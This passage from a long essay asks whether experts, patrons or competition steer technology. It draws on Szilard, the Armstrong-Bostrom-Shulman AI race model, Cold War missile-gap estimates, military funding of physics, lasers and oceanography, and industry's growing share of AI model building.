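Eisenhower saw rule by experts as a danger, but Leo Szilard had wanted something like it since the 1920s. He called his plan the Bund, German for "league". As Palladium describes it, the Bund would choose gifted teenagers and train them to think independently about humanity's largest problems. Members would live on very little and seek no personal glory, and many would take a vow of celibacy. Groups of a few dozen would move into important positions and guide public opinion. Szilard wanted "a spiritual leadership class with inner cohesion" that would renew itself, and he said that, unlike a political party, it was supposed to represent the state.

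In support of this, he later wrote that political problems are often complex but rarely as deep as the scientific problems that physicists had solved in the first half of the century. He reasoned that since physicists had solved theirs quickly through constant discussion, the same method ought to speed up politics.

One objection is that skill in physics gives nobody a right to govern. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but the decision to use it also depends on values, on which physicists have no special authority. Haas pointed out that even technical policies involve choices about who gets what in society and what is given up in return. Under Szilard's plan, the leadership class would also choose its own successors, so the public would have no way to remove it, and members with the same training might share the same mistakes. Open discussion corrects errors in physics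 partly because experiments can show that a respected physicist is wrong, but politics has few tests that clear.

This argument is about whether experts should steer, and they might steer even if they shouldn't. But it also affects how much power they have. Veblen's engineers could not run industry without public consent, and when Szilard proposed in 1945 that scientists should advise the cabinet on nuclear weapons, the politician James Byrnes thought less of him for wanting to make policy.

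The best reply is to claim less than Szilard did. Experts can warn the public about a danger that others are not equipped to see, and they can refuse to work on it, without claiming any right to rule. A doctor who declines to take part in an execution, for example, is not trying to take political power. The reply is especially strong against a commercial patron, because the public did not elect a company's owners either.

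The case for letting experts refuse work is weaker when many scarce experts refuse together and the patron is an elected government. They may then block a policy that voters chose, which is a form of political power even if each of them has only declined a job. An adviser who leaves out an option may also settle the decision. Experts can partly address this concern by publishing their reasoning and disagreements. That would make their influence easier to defend but probably smaller, if Cross is right that united groups persuade best.

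### What should happen if experts are stronger

If this view is right, money alone would not be enough to start a project. Patrons would begin soon after leading experts agreed that a project was feasible, and well-funded projects would stall where those experts stayed away. Researchers would have more say over what they study when several patrons compete for them. They could also slow or stop work by refusing together, for as long as the patron could not find replacements.

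Decisions about using a technology are the hardest test of this view, because by then the patron usually has a working device and needs its inventors less. On this view, experts should still influence these decisions when they are united and leaders are unsure of their own interests. The strongest evidence would be a government giving up a weapon it wanted because its advisers had changed its understanding of the danger.

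This view and the previous one both imply that researchers lose freedom as a technology matures, so evidence of that loss cannot be used to decide between them. The previous view explains the loss by the patron's growing reason to take control, while this one explains it by the spread of knowledge, which leaves experts no longer scarce. The two views differ more clearly on what happens when a patron clashes with a united group of experts who are hard to replace. If patrons routinely overrule such groups and the work continues at the same pace, this view is wrong.

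## The view that competition steers both

On this view, neither patrons nor experts steer the technology. If a competitor is working on the same thing, it will probably develop the technology a little later even if every researcher on a dangerous project refuses to go on or the patron cancels it. Patrons and experts both make real decisions, but those who hold back lose customers, funding or wars to those who don't, and before long the people still in a position to decide are the ones who pressed on.

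The physics of the 1930s fits this view well, because Szilard's secrecy about the nuclear chain reaction was useful while almost nobody else had the idea, but of little use afterwards. He kept the idea secret, and for six years only one other physicist is known to have thought of it, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). In January 1939, news came out that uranium atoms could split, and Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilard asked Joliot-Curie's team in Paris to keep quiet, but they published in March and April. By the end of April, German officials had met in secret to discuss fission.

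If competition steers both scientists and their patrons, a new president, chief executive or chief scientist should make little difference to what gets built, but the disappearance of a rival should make a large difference.

### Selection by war and trade

The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out the long-run version of the argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the idea that technology follows its own path and society has to adjust. Dafoe observed that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims, but he thought one form of it, which he called "military–economic adaptationism", deserved a defence.

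In this view, competition works like natural selection. Societies try different technologies and different ways of organising work and government around them. Some combinations make a society richer or stronger in war, and other societies then copy them or lose ground. As a result, the combinations that compete well survive, whether or not anyone likes living with them.

Japan's rulers, for example, kept out most foreigners from the 1630s. With little fighting at home, they had little reason to keep up with European guns and ships, and they managed without doing so for two centuries. Then the United States sent warships in 1853 and pressed Japan into a treaty, and the government that took power in 1868 began copying Western arms and industry.

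Dafoe treated this mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", which allows for pressures other than war and markets. He also argued that determinists and their critics may both be right, at different scales. A historian sees people making choices in one laboratory over five years, but much the same technologies spreading to nearly every society over five centuries.

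But selection works only after some competitors have lost, which takes time. When Roosevelt approved K-25 in December 1942, no country had yet been harmed by not having an atomic bomb. He acted on what might happen if Germany got one first. To explain a decision like his, we need to know how people behave when they expect to lose.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this, with AI in mind. It has five quantities:

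- n is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ measures how much capability matters. When it is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

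Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, while a disaster is worth 0 to all.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In their simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance when

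s = µ/(en)

or at full safety, if that formula gives more than 1.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no disaster. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 raises its chance of winning to 59.5%, and its chance of winning without a disaster to about 54%. The rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach s = 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster. Each team's chance of winning without a disaster has fallen from 50% to 25%, and neither can improve it alone.

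The results change if the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. Any more, and the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake by taking bigger risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

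| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, with enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same, with µ doubled | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, with five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Competition is therefore not always dangerous in this model. Two teams take every precaution if they dislike each other only moderately and neither knows its own or the other's capability. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because a larger field is more likely to have a winner strong enough to succeed without skipping precautions.

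Much depends on enmity. At e = 1 a team values a disaster and losing the race equally, at zero, so it loses nothing by risking a disaster in a race it would otherwise lose. Few people think like this. In the model's terms, the physicist Arthur Compton had an enmity below 1 even toward Nazi Germany during the war. When a colleague raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Compton thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance, according to a recollection that Ord quotes.

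The model also assumes that precautions always slow development. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety for their system to work at all. This is plausible for reliability, but less so for precautions against rare disasters, because a product can work for years without them. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Teams in the model also cannot sign agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements, mergers and shared technology as remedies.

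The model's most important simplification, for the question of who steers, is that each team acts as a single decision-maker. No researcher can refuse an order, and no investor can overrule a director. The model therefore describes what a united team would do under competition, and it cannot show that competition overrides people inside the team who want something else. It also assumes that the teams really are in a race.

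### Racing against nobody

Belfield thinks two of the most important races of the twentieth century were not actually races. The physicists who pressed for an American atomic bomb were afraid of a German one. But in 1942 the German leadership decided against an all-out effort, because a bomb would have come too late for the war and Germany needed the materials and labour elsewhere.

Ord, writing in the same year, judged that racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew then. German officials had started a nuclear project early, and Germany could have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 German physicists had a reactor experiment producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Above all, the German project lacked outstanding scientists, because many had fled the Nazis.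 Ord accepts that racing slightly sped up the German programme, because the Germans saw signs of American work. But he thinks it was reasonable to worry most about Hitler being the only one with a bomb.

Ord seems right about the decision to start, and Belfield himself grants that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. But Belfield has the stronger argument about what should come next, because a fear that was reasonable in 1939 doesn't justify going on for years without checking whether it is still true.

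The "missile gap" is a clearer case of error. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, and a panel of experts warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind. Analysts at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, worked long hours on how to survive a surprise attack. The evidence for a Soviet lead was thin. In an assessment from about 1960, published in the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, American intelligence analysts could not identify a single operational Soviet missile unit beyond the test range, although they believed series production was under way.

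American agencies disagreed about the number of Soviet missiles. An internal CIA history (1975) traces the disagreement to estimates prepared in late 1959. According to a CIA briefing note from May 1961, the Army and Navy had forecast the previous year that the Soviet Union would have 50 missiles in mid-1961, while the CIA had forecast 150 and the Air Force 200. That September, the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) made a "sharp downward revision", to between 10 and 25 launchers. Belfield, following the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, puts the true figure at four, when the United States had about forty missiles.

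A few years earlier there had been a "bomber gap". At a Soviet display in 1955, pilots apparently flew the same ten aircraft past the reviewing stand in different formations. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that this gave the impression of at least 20 bombers, from which analysts could infer a fleet of up to 40.

### Why belief is enough to move money

People respond to what they believe about a rival, even when the belief is false. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologists' standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. An arms race can start the same way. A government that boasts about weapons it doesn't have, as Nikita Khrushchev did about his missiles, may provoke its opponent into building real ones.

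A small extension of the race model shows how much the belief matters. Keep the two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, but let each team think there is only a probability q that the other exists. Cutting safety now helps only if the rival is real, so the gain falls to qεs. The cost rises to ε(1 − q/2), because a team without a rival is certain to win. The balance is at

s = (1 − q/2)/q

A team that is certain it has a rival chooses a safety level of 0.5, as before, and runs a 50% risk of disaster for nothing if the rival doesn't exist. When the probability of a rival, q, is 0.8, the team chooses 0.75, and when q is two-thirds or below it takes every precaution. The threshold is high because going faster raises the team's risk of disaster. When a government spends money to compete instead, a much smaller chance of a rival can be enough, because wasting part of a budget on a false warning is less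 serious than ignoring a true one and perhaps losing a war.

Some of the people giving the warning also stand to gain from it. The Air Force, which would operate many of the American missiles, made the highest forecast of Soviet ones. Gresham, writing in a popular history magazine, reports that its Strategic Air Command wanted some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number the country built. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article about American weapons-buying, describes a related habit among programme managers, who inflate what their technology will do in order to win resources. This does not prove that the Air Force analysts were insincere. But when a race exists only in belief, the people who supply that belief have considerable control over the race. In these cases they were a mixture of experts and military patrons, so the false races are better evidence for the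 other two views than for this one.

A race of this kind can end when one side checks what its rival is doing. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird (2013) credits the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites with the breakthrough in knowledge of Soviet forces. Ord gives a smaller example from the Second World War. By mid-1943 some leading American scientists were so worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material that they began working out how to do it themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try.

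This is compatible with the race model, in which information makes disaster more likely, because people learn different things in the two cases. The teams in the model already know that they have rivals and learn how strong every team is, whereas the satellites showed that the rival had hardly begun. Both cases fit Ord's rule that work tends to speed up when people learn that rivals are close and slow down when they learn that rivals are not. He thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their programme if they had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got.

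But correcting the belief does not always stop the spending. Belfield notes that the United States did not slow its missile programme in 1960–62, even as the gap disappeared. If fear of the Soviet lead had been the programme's only motive, officials should have cut it back after the new estimate. One explanation is that the armed forces and their suppliers wanted the missiles anyway, which would favour the view that patrons decide. Another is that officials expected the Soviet Union to catch up, which it began trying to do a few years later. In that case competition would still have steered the programme, but it would have been competition with a future rival, which photographs could not rule out.

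### The open door

Even a real rival leaves people some choice. Lynn White, a historian of the Middle Ages, argued that the stirrup made heavily armed cavalry possible in eighth-century Europe and so helped to bring about feudalism. Critics called this determinism, but White thought of a new technology as an open door, and people can choose whether to go through it. Roland (2009), a historian of military technology, borrowed this image in *War and Technology* and added that someone has to open the door as well, so people choose twice, when they invent something and when they adopt it. Inventors and adopters often know each other. Those keen to go through "may hire agents to open the door for them", and inventors may tempt others to follow.

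The war chariot, one of Roland's examples, at first seems to fit Dafoe's account of selection very well. After it reached the eastern Mediterranean in the eighteenth century BCE, states from Egypt to Mesopotamia either adopted it or dropped out of the competition. At Kadesh in 1275 BCE the Egyptians and Hittites fielded about 5,000 chariots. Within a century the chariot had lost its dominance, and historians still disagree about why. Iron weapons may have helped foot soldiers resist it, or the cost of the arms race may have bankrupted the states that depended on it. If the second explanation is right, the competition that forced states to adopt the chariot also ruined them.

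Roland also points out that countries under similar pressure made different choices. Between the world wars, Britain and the United States, separated from continental Europe by water, developed long-range bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters.

Roland (2020) concluded in *Is military technology deterministic?* that "nothing in human behavior is deterministic". This is true, but the stronger form of the competition argument needs only that most people will not accept the losses that come with refusing to compete. A Bronze Age king could refuse to buy chariots, much as a shopkeeper can refuse to match a competitor's prices, but both would lose by it. Roland had come close to granting this in 2009, when he wrote that the social system around a door can sustain itself and carry people "into realms that they would not otherwise have chosen to enter".

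Jedlička, at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to a similar fatalism in AI forecasts in which people gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government. He complains that these scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it, as if the public would simply watch. But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks expectations of powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology before it arrives, in which case forecasting unstoppable progress might help to prevent it.

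The race model also leaves out the public. But Jedlička's examples offer little encouragement to anyone who wants to stop a technology. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that present-day protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed movement may strengthen what it opposed. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to go on treating AI differently. If he is right, a movement that wins in one of them may only hand the lead to the others, unless it also wins there or persuades its own government to seek a common limit.

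## Does a patron's money change what researchers study?

Researchers who depend on military money should end up studying what the military wants if patrons decide, but they should be able to pursue their own interests if experts have more power. American physics after 1945 is the obvious case to examine, because within a few years nearly all its money came from one kind of patron.

### Physics on a military budget

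American spending on basic physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War, or about 24% a year. Defence agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Their share rose even though Congress had in the meantime created the National Science Foundation, roughly the civilian patron that Vannevar Bush had asked for. The historian Paul Forman gathered these figures in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), and Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, went through them in a lecture.

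These shares count the Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency. It was legally a civilian body, but it was responsible for the nuclear weapons complex. It also paid for most of the country's large particle accelerators, such as the Bevatron at Berkeley, which physicists used to find new particles. A physicist could therefore be funded entirely by what Forman counted as military money and never work on anything with a military use.

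The military's money did more than displace other money. On these figures, the 2% that came from elsewhere in 1954 was worth roughly half the entire prewar budget. Many postwar physicists owed their laboratories and even their careers to the military, so it is hard to say what they would have studied without its money.

Forman thought the military had redirected physics towards techniques and devices that it could use. Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), quote Forman's charge that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had". Forman thought the people paying for the work saw it only as a means to an end.

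Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, was more favourable to the same patronage, arguing that the military's money gave physicists new opportunities without taking away their independence. In his account, physics flourished and became more varied. Particle physics grew along with the kinds of electronics the armed forces needed. Physicists also gained influence over their patron. From 1951 a Science Advisory Committee gave them access to the White House, which they used to help speed up the country's missile programme.

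The two historians disagree more about what to compare postwar physics with than about the facts. Forman's charge implies that physicists would have asked deeper questions if someone else had been paying, while Kevles compared postwar physics with the much smaller field that came before it. Both could be right if military money added new subjects faster than it drew people away from old ones.

Some physicists' recollections support Kevles. In the late 1950s and 1960s, Robert Dicke's group at Princeton and several others began testing Einstein's theory of gravity, which was of little practical use to the military. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) reports that military agencies seemed comfortable paying for whatever the group wanted to investigate. Irwin Shapiro recalls in it that the military made no attempt to guide his research on relativity.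 In another recollection, the military was "absolutely the most wonderful way to get money" because its mission at the time was to train scientists.

According to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), Brueckner, a theoretical physicist who advised the government on weapons, warned in a lecture that massive support for military research was pulling people away from fundamental problems. He was working for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon advisory body, at the time, so he had little to gain by saying this.

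Shapiro's and Brueckner's accounts are compatible. An agency that let one physicist work freely on gravity could still have drawn ten others into radar. And people who got money for their own ideas are unlikely to know much about what happened to the ideas that no agency wanted.

### Masers and lasers

Quantum electronics, the field in Forman's title, grew out of the maser, which amplifies microwaves by making excited atoms or molecules give up their energy in step. A laser does the same with light. Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University had a maser working in 1954.

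The laser's early history at first seems to support Forman. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) describes how a member of the Air Force's research office approached Townes and other senior Columbia physicists early in 1957 and suggested that they extend the maser to shorter wavelengths. Most physicists expected this to be difficult, because the device might need too much power and a cavity too small to make. At the end of that summer, Townes worked through the equations and realised that visible light would probably be easier than infrared. He applied to the Air Force for money in July 1958, and it came quickly.

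The Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was even more generous. Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student, had worked out his own design and taken it to TRG, a small company that got most of its income from defence contracts. TRG asked ARPA for $300,000. ARPA was interested in beam weapons and had more money than it could easily spend, so it awarded the company $999,000 for a secret programme.

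Theodore Maiman, who belonged to neither group, built the first laser in 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories in California. He used a kind of ruby that Arthur Schawlow, Townes's collaborator at Bell Laboratories, had rejected. A published estimate also suggested that ruby converted only about 1% of the energy it absorbed into the form a laser needed, but Maiman mistrusted the estimate. His supervisor doubted the idea too, but Hughes let its scientists follow their own ideas and paid for the work with its own money.

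By the end of the year, company laboratories at Hughes, IBM, Bell and Varian had produced five kinds of working laser. Columbia's Air Force project was stuck on technical problems, such as potassium vapour that attacked the seals of its glass tube. The military had encouraged the idea and funded it generously, but had not picked the winning design.

Military patronage still played a part at Hughes. A history of the military's response to the laser, published by the American Institute of Physics, describes Hughes as a defence firm with only one real customer. Maiman had recently designed a lightweight ruby maser for the Army's Signal Corps, and the ruby that gave him his first signs of success was left over from maser experiments. Military contracts had helped give him the skills and the material, although no officer had asked him for a laser.

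Bromberg thought the laser won support so easily because it had something for everyone. It promised chemists and physicists a better instrument, telephone companies a new way to communicate, and ARPA a possible defence against missiles. It also raised interesting questions in physics. Officials in the military research offices were often loyal to their scientific disciplines as well as to the armed forces. Companies offered researchers freedom because trained scientists were scarce. This fits the view that experts have more bargaining power than their patrons.

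In a later article, *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), Bromberg challenged the claim that military money had distorted physics. Drawing on physicists' papers, she found that people who built military devices were also working on the foundations of quantum theory at the same time. Her main example, Marlan Scully, used each kind of work to help the other. This is good evidence that a physicist could do both, but weaker evidence about physics as a whole, because device work and foundational questions are unusually closely related in quantum optics.

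Once the laser worked, the armed forces became much more interested in directing its development. Seidel (1988), in *How the Military Responded to the Laser*, quotes a 1962 letter in which Major General August Schomburg wrote that the laser might be "the biggest breakthrough in the weapons area since the atomic bomb." At the time, nearly every Army, Navy and Air Force agency had a laser project or plans for one. Seidel thought heavy spending and rivalry between the services shifted the effort too early from research to building bigger devices.

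The laser therefore fits the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which owners allow freedom early on and take control as the payoff gets closer. The rivalry also somewhat supports the view that competition steers both sides. An Army laboratory had a reason to scale up its laser before the physics was ready if it feared that the Air Force would do so first.

### How money reached the classroom

Kaiser calls Forman's argument "dollar determinism" because it does not explain how a Navy grant influences a physicist's ideas. Kaiser's own research suggests that the influence is less direct and comes through teaching.

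In the 1930s, students taking oral examinations at Caltech had to discuss what quantum theory implied about the role of the observer. By the 1950s they were advised to memorise standard problems. Kaiser compared departments and found no correlation between how they taught quantum theory and where their students went to work, which weakens the obvious explanation that teaching changed because the military wanted people who could calculate.

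Class size explained the difference much better. In the mid-1950s, the graduate courses that still spent about 13% of their material on interpretation averaged 13 students, while those that spent less than 3% on it averaged 39. Large classes make philosophical discussions hard to hold and essays even harder to mark.

Other countries fit the pattern. Universities in Canada and Britain grew in much the same way and used similar textbooks. Western European universities faced little enrolment pressure after the war, and their textbooks kept long philosophical sections. After American enrolments fell, essay questions made up 40% of Stanford's general examinations. In 1972 the department also started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics".

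But the classes were large partly because the government wanted more physicists. One official wrote in 1950 that the country should "stockpile" scientific manpower like any other war material. By 1953, three-quarters of the physicists who had finished doctorates with the Atomic Energy Commission's support had gone to work for the commission. Military patronage thus changed how Americans learned quantum theory, but it would be a mistake to call this steering, because nobody had decided on the change and no patron seems to have wanted it.

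Physicists also had some influence over how much their patrons spent. In the 1950s the scholar Nicholas DeWitt estimated that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many people a year in engineering and applied science as the United States, but his category included agriculture and health. Kaiser calculated that removing those fields and adding science and mathematics would have reduced the Soviet lead to a tenth of its size. DeWitt had added many caveats, but the physicist Hans Bethe repeated the ratio without knowing where it came from.

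After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Isidor Rabi, who chaired Eisenhower's science advisers, urged the president to use the launch as a pretext for closing the "manpower gap". In 1958 Congress voted about $1 billion for education, restricted to fields it considered relevant to defence. The experts used fear of a rival to influence their patron, much as the Air Force did with its forecasts of Soviet missiles.

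Their influence did not last. The physicists' job registry had 449 candidates for 514 posts in 1963, but 1,053 candidates for 53 posts in 1971.

### The Navy's ocean

If military money redirected any science, it should have redirected American oceanography. Oceanographers depended mostly on the Navy, which was chiefly interested in submarines, while physicists had several military patrons with wide interests.

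*Science on a Mission* (Oreskes, 2020) examines how much military funding changed what oceanographers studied. Its clearest evidence concerns what they neglected. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a research submersible the Navy had paid for, to look for giant squid. According to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, the Navy wanted to know about the terrain of the seabed and the water that submarines travelled through, and sea life was not one of its priorities.

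Military needs also led to basic discoveries. Sonar works badly near the thermocline, a layer where water temperature changes rapidly with depth, so the Navy paid oceanographers to study it. Watkins and Ohnesorge write in *Science on a Mission*, a review of the book, that this work helped produce an important model of how water circulates in the deep ocean. Oreskes concluded that the Navy had drawn attention to something almost everyone else had ignored. Research for the Navy's purposes also led to the discovery of hydrothermal vents.

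The Navy had a more direct effect on who could see the results. It classified much of its sea-floor data, so researchers could not discuss it openly, and Oreskes argued that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics. Some oceanographers got around the rules by publishing maps that showed the overall shape of the sea floor but deliberately left out the details. These restrictions left clear evidence, unlike influence over the choice of topic, because researchers who wanted to publish had to ask permission or evade the rules.

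Some oceanographers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts rebelled because they thought the Navy had too much influence over the institution's priorities. Dependence on a patron could also affect scientists' advice. One senior Woods Hole administrator campaigned for burying nuclear waste in the seabed, which could have brought his research programme government money, and he disputed or disregarded evidence that the burial might be unsafe.

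Many people who worked on Navy contracts would deny that the Navy directed their research. In their experience, the Office of Naval Research looked for the best scientists and let them choose their problems. They might add that no funder can pay for everything, and that preferring physical oceanography to squid research is not the same as giving orders.

That fairly describes how a single grant might have worked, but it does not answer Oreskes's main point. A patron that never gives an order can still change a whole field by paying for some parts of it and not others, especially if researchers have no other source of funding. The National Science Foundation had too little money in the 1950s to offer much help.

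Oreskes also gave a reason to distrust scientists' memories. She argued that oceanographers had more often played down the military motives for their projects afterwards than exaggerated the projects' military value to get money from the Navy. The usual account was that they had exaggerated, or "painted their projects blue". Some of those who played down the motives may have been deceiving themselves, and others shared the Navy's anti-communism and so never noticed a conflict. Watkins and Ohnesorge think this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge research by asking scientists what motivated them.

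If they are right, Shapiro's memory of having been free is weaker evidence than it seems. But if we discount every scientist who reports having been free, no testimony could count against Oreskes. The neglected subjects and classified maps are better evidence, since they don't depend on anyone's memory.

A patron that chooses the question doesn't necessarily get the answer it wants. In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) mention a military-funded project that interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Mathematicians developed game theory to study war, and it later became important in peace studies and evolutionary biology. Heyck and Kaiser conclude that the source and scale of the money did not determine the results.

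### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Historians can't rerun the Cold War with a different patron. Economists have come closer by looking at many grants at once.

The US National Institutes of Health lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it also issues calls for research on particular subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to move away from their existing work. Even a small change of topic required a substantial amount. He also found that the extra cost might be worth paying, because the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists.

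This supports the view that experts have some power, since redirecting established researchers is expensive for patrons. However, medical researchers who ignore a targeted call can still apply for an ordinary grant, whereas a Cold War oceanographer had fewer other sources of funding. By Emerson's rule, patrons should be able to redirect scientists for less money when those scientists have no alternative.

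A patron can also change what a field studies by training new people instead of persuading established scientists to switch subjects. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, could pay for a student's doctorate in nuclear physics and then offer the student a job. Myers's result is therefore consistent with a field changing a great deal in twenty years even though its individual scientists rarely change subject.

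In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Tania Babina, Alex Xi He and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite case, in which a patron withdraws. They linked grant records from 22 American universities to patents, publications and census data on careers. They then identified large, temporary cuts to federal funding in narrow fields and followed the researchers already working in those fields.

After a funding cut, these researchers made up part of the loss with more money from private sources. They published less, and the lost publications tended to be the better and more basic ones. Fewer people went into high-tech start-ups. Patents increased, but other inventors cited the additional ones less, and private companies owned them more often.

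The study is stronger evidence than anyone's recollections because it compares the same people before and after a change they did not choose. But the researchers' total funding fell as its sources changed, and the two effects are hard to separate. The study also mostly measures what became of the research rather than what the researchers chose to study. A chemist might run the same experiment for either patron but publish the result for one and patent it for the other. That difference would still matter a good deal to other chemists, who can read a paper freely but may need a licence to use a patented invention.

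### Who pays for AI models

AI research has moved to new patrons faster than physics did. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, academic laboratories built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, counted 87 from companies and one from a university in 2025.

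| Source | What it counts | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | The largest models | 11% in 2010, 96% in 2021 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The most computing-intensive quarter of notable models, by teams from industry alone | About 81% in 2022 |
| Stanford HAI | Notable models of any size | 91.6% in 2025 |

The percentages do not form a single trend, because each source counts something different. People also choose the notable models by hand, so a useful but obscure university model may be missing. Even so, all three sources show companies far ahead.

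The reason is mostly the cost of computing. Besiroglu and colleagues found that company researchers at a leading conference in 2021 reported using hardware five times as powerful as what other researchers reported. Companies also had the engineers needed to run large clusters of chips, which doctoral students seldom do. The pattern may be weaker in China, where state-sponsored laboratories give researchers far more computing power than academics elsewhere usually get.

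These figures show who built the models, and therefore roughly who paid. They show much less about military patrons, because a company's model counts as industry's whether or not an armed force buys it. Academics could also still study whatever they like even if companies build most of the large models.

### What AI researchers study

Besiroglu and colleagues looked for an effect on research topics in about 1.2 million papers from the 25 largest branches of machine learning. They gauged how much computing power each branch needed by counting terms such as "GPU" (the type of chip used for training) and "large-scale" in the abstracts. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in such terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. The fall was steeper for language research, at 2.76% for language modelling.

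They conclude that academics are moving towards research that needs less computing power. This is plausible, but academics' shrinking share of papers doesn't prove it. If companies published twice as many papers on language models and academics kept publishing the same number, the academic share would fall even if no academic changed subject. The words in an abstract are also only a rough measure of how much computing power an experiment used.

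Their evidence about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 for anyone to use, is more persuasive. The number of papers studying BERT or its close relatives at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, almost 3% of all papers there. These researchers could not have afforded to train many such models, so they studied the one Google had released.

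Google did not need to fund or direct these researchers to influence what they studied. The submersible Alvin had a similar effect on oceanography. Its designers had military work in mind, and scientists then explored the places it could reach. A company that gives away a model can likewise influence what academics study, and may benefit from their unpaid testing. But academics also gained a subject they could not have studied otherwise, which is close to what Kevles said about physicists and accelerators.

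Military patrons have been more explicit about what they want. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman (2024) read the US Department of Defense's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, especially those addressed to AI researchers. They found that even when the department labelled a call as basic research, it asked for work that served its plans for fighting wars. They also found that officials repeatedly praised the progress of a military technology, admitted a remaining problem, and used that problem to justify more research.

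This is good evidence of what research the patron wanted, but it does not show what the researchers did with the money. The physicists who tested relativity at the military's expense are a reason not to assume that these researchers did what the call described. Settling the question would require comparing the funded researchers' later papers with those of similar applicants who were turned down.

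In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, William Agnew and colleagues analysed papers on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and the patents that cited them. Most of the documents involved detecting or analysing human bodies and body parts, although some authors avoided saying so by calling people "objects". The number of papers linked to patents that could support surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

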